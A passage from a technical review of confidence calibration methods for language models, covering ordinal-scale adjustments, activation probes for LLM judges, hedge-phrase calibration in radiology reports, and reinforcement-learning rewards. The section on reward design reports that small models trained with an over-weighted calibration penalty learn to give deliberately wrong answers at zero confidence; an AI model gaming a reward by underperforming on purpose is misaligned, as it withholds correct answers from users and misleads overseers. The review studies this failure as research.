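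Many commercial systems don't reveal token probabilities. In *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs*, Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2025) instead asked older models to state a probability for every label on an ordinal scale. They then adjusted the confidence in the chosen label by adding up the probabilities of all the labels, each weighted by 1 ÷ (1 + its distance from the chosen one). Suppose a model gives 60% to label 4 on a five-point scale. If the other 40% is on label 5, the adjusted confidence is 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 2 = 80%. If the other 40% is on label 1, the adjusted confidence is 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 4 = 70%. The adjustment can only raise the figure, so the result measures how close the chosen label is likely to be to the correct one, rather than the chance that it is exactly right. On the researchers' own set of conversations, the adjustment and a prompt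 to reflect together raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.74 but left ECE roughly unchanged at 0.17.

### With the model's activations

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, used an LLM judge's activations instead of its rating. Without changing the judge, they fitted a linear probe to the activations at the last token of its reply to predict whether the verdict was correct, using the Brier score as the measure of error. They trained the probe on about 23,000 pairs of texts from a collection called PPE, in which the better text was known from an objective check or human preference.

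They compared the probe with the confidence that the judge stated and with the level of agreement among ten repeated verdicts. These are the ECEs for two of the judges:

| Judge | Test set | Stated confidence | Agreement of ten | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | PPE, objective checks | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B | JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B | RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
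| Qwen 32B | PPE, objective checks | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B | JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B | RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe took about a tenth as much computation as repeating the verdict ten times. It was best on data like its training set and on JudgeBench, which it had not seen, but worst on RewardBench. The pairs in RewardBench are easier, so a judge that is always very confident looks well calibrated there, while the probe is too cautious. Radharapu and colleagues argue that caution is desirable in medicine or law. But it is also the same error as in the exam example, in the opposite direction, because the probe learned how often verdicts are right on hard material and applied that rate to easy material.

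The comparison favours the probe in that it learned from thousands of marked verdicts, whereas the stated confidence got no correction. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, stated confidence was competitive with a linear probe on ECE once it had been corrected with isotonic regression. Some of the probe's advantage in calibration may therefore come from the marked verdicts. No correction can improve the ratings' discrimination, but a probe can discriminate better, as with Cacioli's probe of Gemma 3 4B, described earlier.

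### When the rating is a phrase

Wang and colleagues calibrate certainty phrases by changing how often a speaker should use each one, so a doctor can keep using words instead of converting "likely" into a number such as 63%. They treat each phrase as a spread of probabilities. Shifting the spread for "maybe" slightly could improve calibration, but no English phrase would match the new spread. So they look for swaps between existing phrases, such as replacing 30% of the uses of "likely" with "maybe".

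To find the swaps, it calculates how much replacing one phrase with another would change the ECE, for every pair of phrases. It then solves an *optimal transport* problem, which means finding the way to move quantities from one set of places to another that minimizes a total, here the total change in ECE. A penalty keeps the overall mix of phrases close to the original. Without it, the recommended swaps might replace every phrase with "maybe".

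The researchers tried this on 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital. Radiologists were generally underconfident about common findings such as atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about more ambiguous ones such as infection. Conditions they called "possible" were present more often than the word suggests, and "likely" ones less often. For oedema, a build-up of fluid, replacing some uses of "present" and "likely" with "may", as the method recommended, reduced the error on reports set aside for testing. The result depends on a small language model that extracted the phrases from the reports and was somewhat less accurate on the CT reports, which served as the ground truth. Nobody has tested whether radiologists could follow such advice.

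The language models in the study, all from 2024, chose from 12 phrases whose meanings GPT-4o had defined. On TruthfulQA, where the models were badly overconfident, swapping phrases cut the ECE from 0.22 to 0.10 for GPT-4o and from 0.25 to 0.04 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On science questions, where both started at 0.07 or below, swapping made no real difference. Converting the phrases to numbers and correcting those worked about as well, so the benefit of swapping phrases is that the output is still language. Before any correction, phrases also had smaller errors than stated percentages. GPT-4o's ECE on the science questions was 0.07 with phrases and 0.18 with percentages.

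*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) changes the wording with system prompts alone, which tell a model to reflect on how sure it is and express that in its answer. The prompts improved the paper's score by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the results to those of a plain request for uncertainty 83% of the time. But the score measures whether the wording matches the model's consistency over 20 further replies, not its accuracy, so a model that sounds certain and repeats the same mistake 20 times gets the top score.

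### Training the model to rate itself

Reinforcement learning has a model produce many answers and makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely in future. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (f − c)²

As before, f is the stated confidence, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports f = p, the expected reward is p². That is 0.81 for an answer with a 90% chance of being right and 0.36 for one with a 60% chance, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

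Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed. The model got 63.0% right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 under the usual reward, and 62.1% right with an ECE of 0.03 under the new reward. On six other sets of questions, the new reward gave an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the usual reward and 0.40 for the model before training. The improvement in calibration therefore carried over to new material, but confidence and accuracy still differed by about 20 points on average.

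If the calibration penalty is too large relative to the reward for correct answers, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose the penalty counts double and the best answer to a hard question has a 40% chance of being right. Giving that answer with 40% confidence scores 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores exactly 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that small models do learn to do this. With the doubled penalty, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. With the penalty as the only reward, accuracy dropped to almost zero. Some replies read "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. A model that gives only wrong answers with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated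 but useless, so a report of better calibration after training should always include the accuracy.

A second obstacle is that a model can learn only from ratings it gives. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models put fewer than 5% of their ratings below 50% before training. They prove that training pushes a model towards or away from a rating in proportion to how often the model gives it, so the frequency of a rating that appears once in a thousand answers hardly changes. After training with Damani's reward, Qwen3-8B still kept to a few high values. Its accuracy was 39% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

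Their remedy is to train the model on examples before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is halfway between the share it got right and that answer's own mark, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If it got 30 of 50 right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. The examples cover all levels of confidence equally. This preparation lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Damani's method from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions.

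The same study compared four rating formats after training, providing rare evidence on the effect of scale length. On mathematics, AUROC was 0.80 with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", 0.84 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.86 with probabilities in steps of either 0.05 or 0.01. The finer steps increased the number of possible values from 21 to 101 but hardly changed discrimination.

Other schemes apply the Brier score to different quantities. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies it to the probabilities of all the rating tokens, which rewards a model for putting all its probability on the single best number. If this training worked perfectly, taking the mean over the digits would add no information. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

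The lack of low ratings also explains why a preregistered attempt by Cacioli to train Gemma 3 4B failed at first. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the target confidence for each question rose with the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli kept only questions whose most frequent answer was right. That removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets, so the model learned to say 95% whatever the question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy by nearly 8 points. Under the preregistered rules, this result meant stopping.

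Cacioli then ran an unplanned version with all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, and a control with shuffled targets stayed at chance, so the gain came from the targets. But the model now gave almost only two ratings, 5% and 95%, because it had answered most training questions correctly either every time or never. Answers rated 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and those rated 95% were right 77.1% of the time. A two-row correction table would fix that calibration error but would not restore the accuracy, which again fell by about 8 points.

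### What a correction can't recover

Once even odds and ignorance have both been rated 4 on a true–false scale, no correction based only on the rating can separate them, because it converts every 4 to the same value. If that value is 50%, it may be perfectly calibrated both for coin tosses and for claims about the birthdays of strangers' grandmothers, so no calibration test will show that the distinction has been lost.

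The methods that use more than the rating could in principle distinguish the reasons for a middle rating, but nobody has designed them to do so. Two claims can have the same mean over the digits and different spreads, but the judgment-distribution study did not test whether the spread reflects the reason for a middle rating. The judge probes learn only from whether a verdict was correct, and guesses about coins and about unknown birthdays are both right half the time. To tell them apart, a probe would need training examples labelled by reason. The Brier reward cannot distinguish the two kinds of guess either, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

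A separate "cannot judge" answer distinguishes the cases from the start, provided that it is defined by missing evidence and not by low confidence. Tan and colleagues build on a scoring rule that ties abstention to confidence instead. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a model that maximizes its expected score abstains on both the coin and the birthday, so abstaining means the same as a low rating.

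Models may use the option that way even without such a rule. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o abstained more often on questions where its confidence had been low. Prompt writers can at least specify the right distinction, with wording such as "choose 'cannot judge' if you lack the information, but not if the chances are even." Including a few claims about coins and dice in the test questions would show whether the model follows this instruction. Tan and colleagues leave open how to rate a "cannot judge" answer, since a model could be 100% confident that it lacks the information or offer a guess with a confidence near 0%. The prompt therefore also needs a rule for this rating, and the marked answers for any correction table should come from the prompt that includes the new option.
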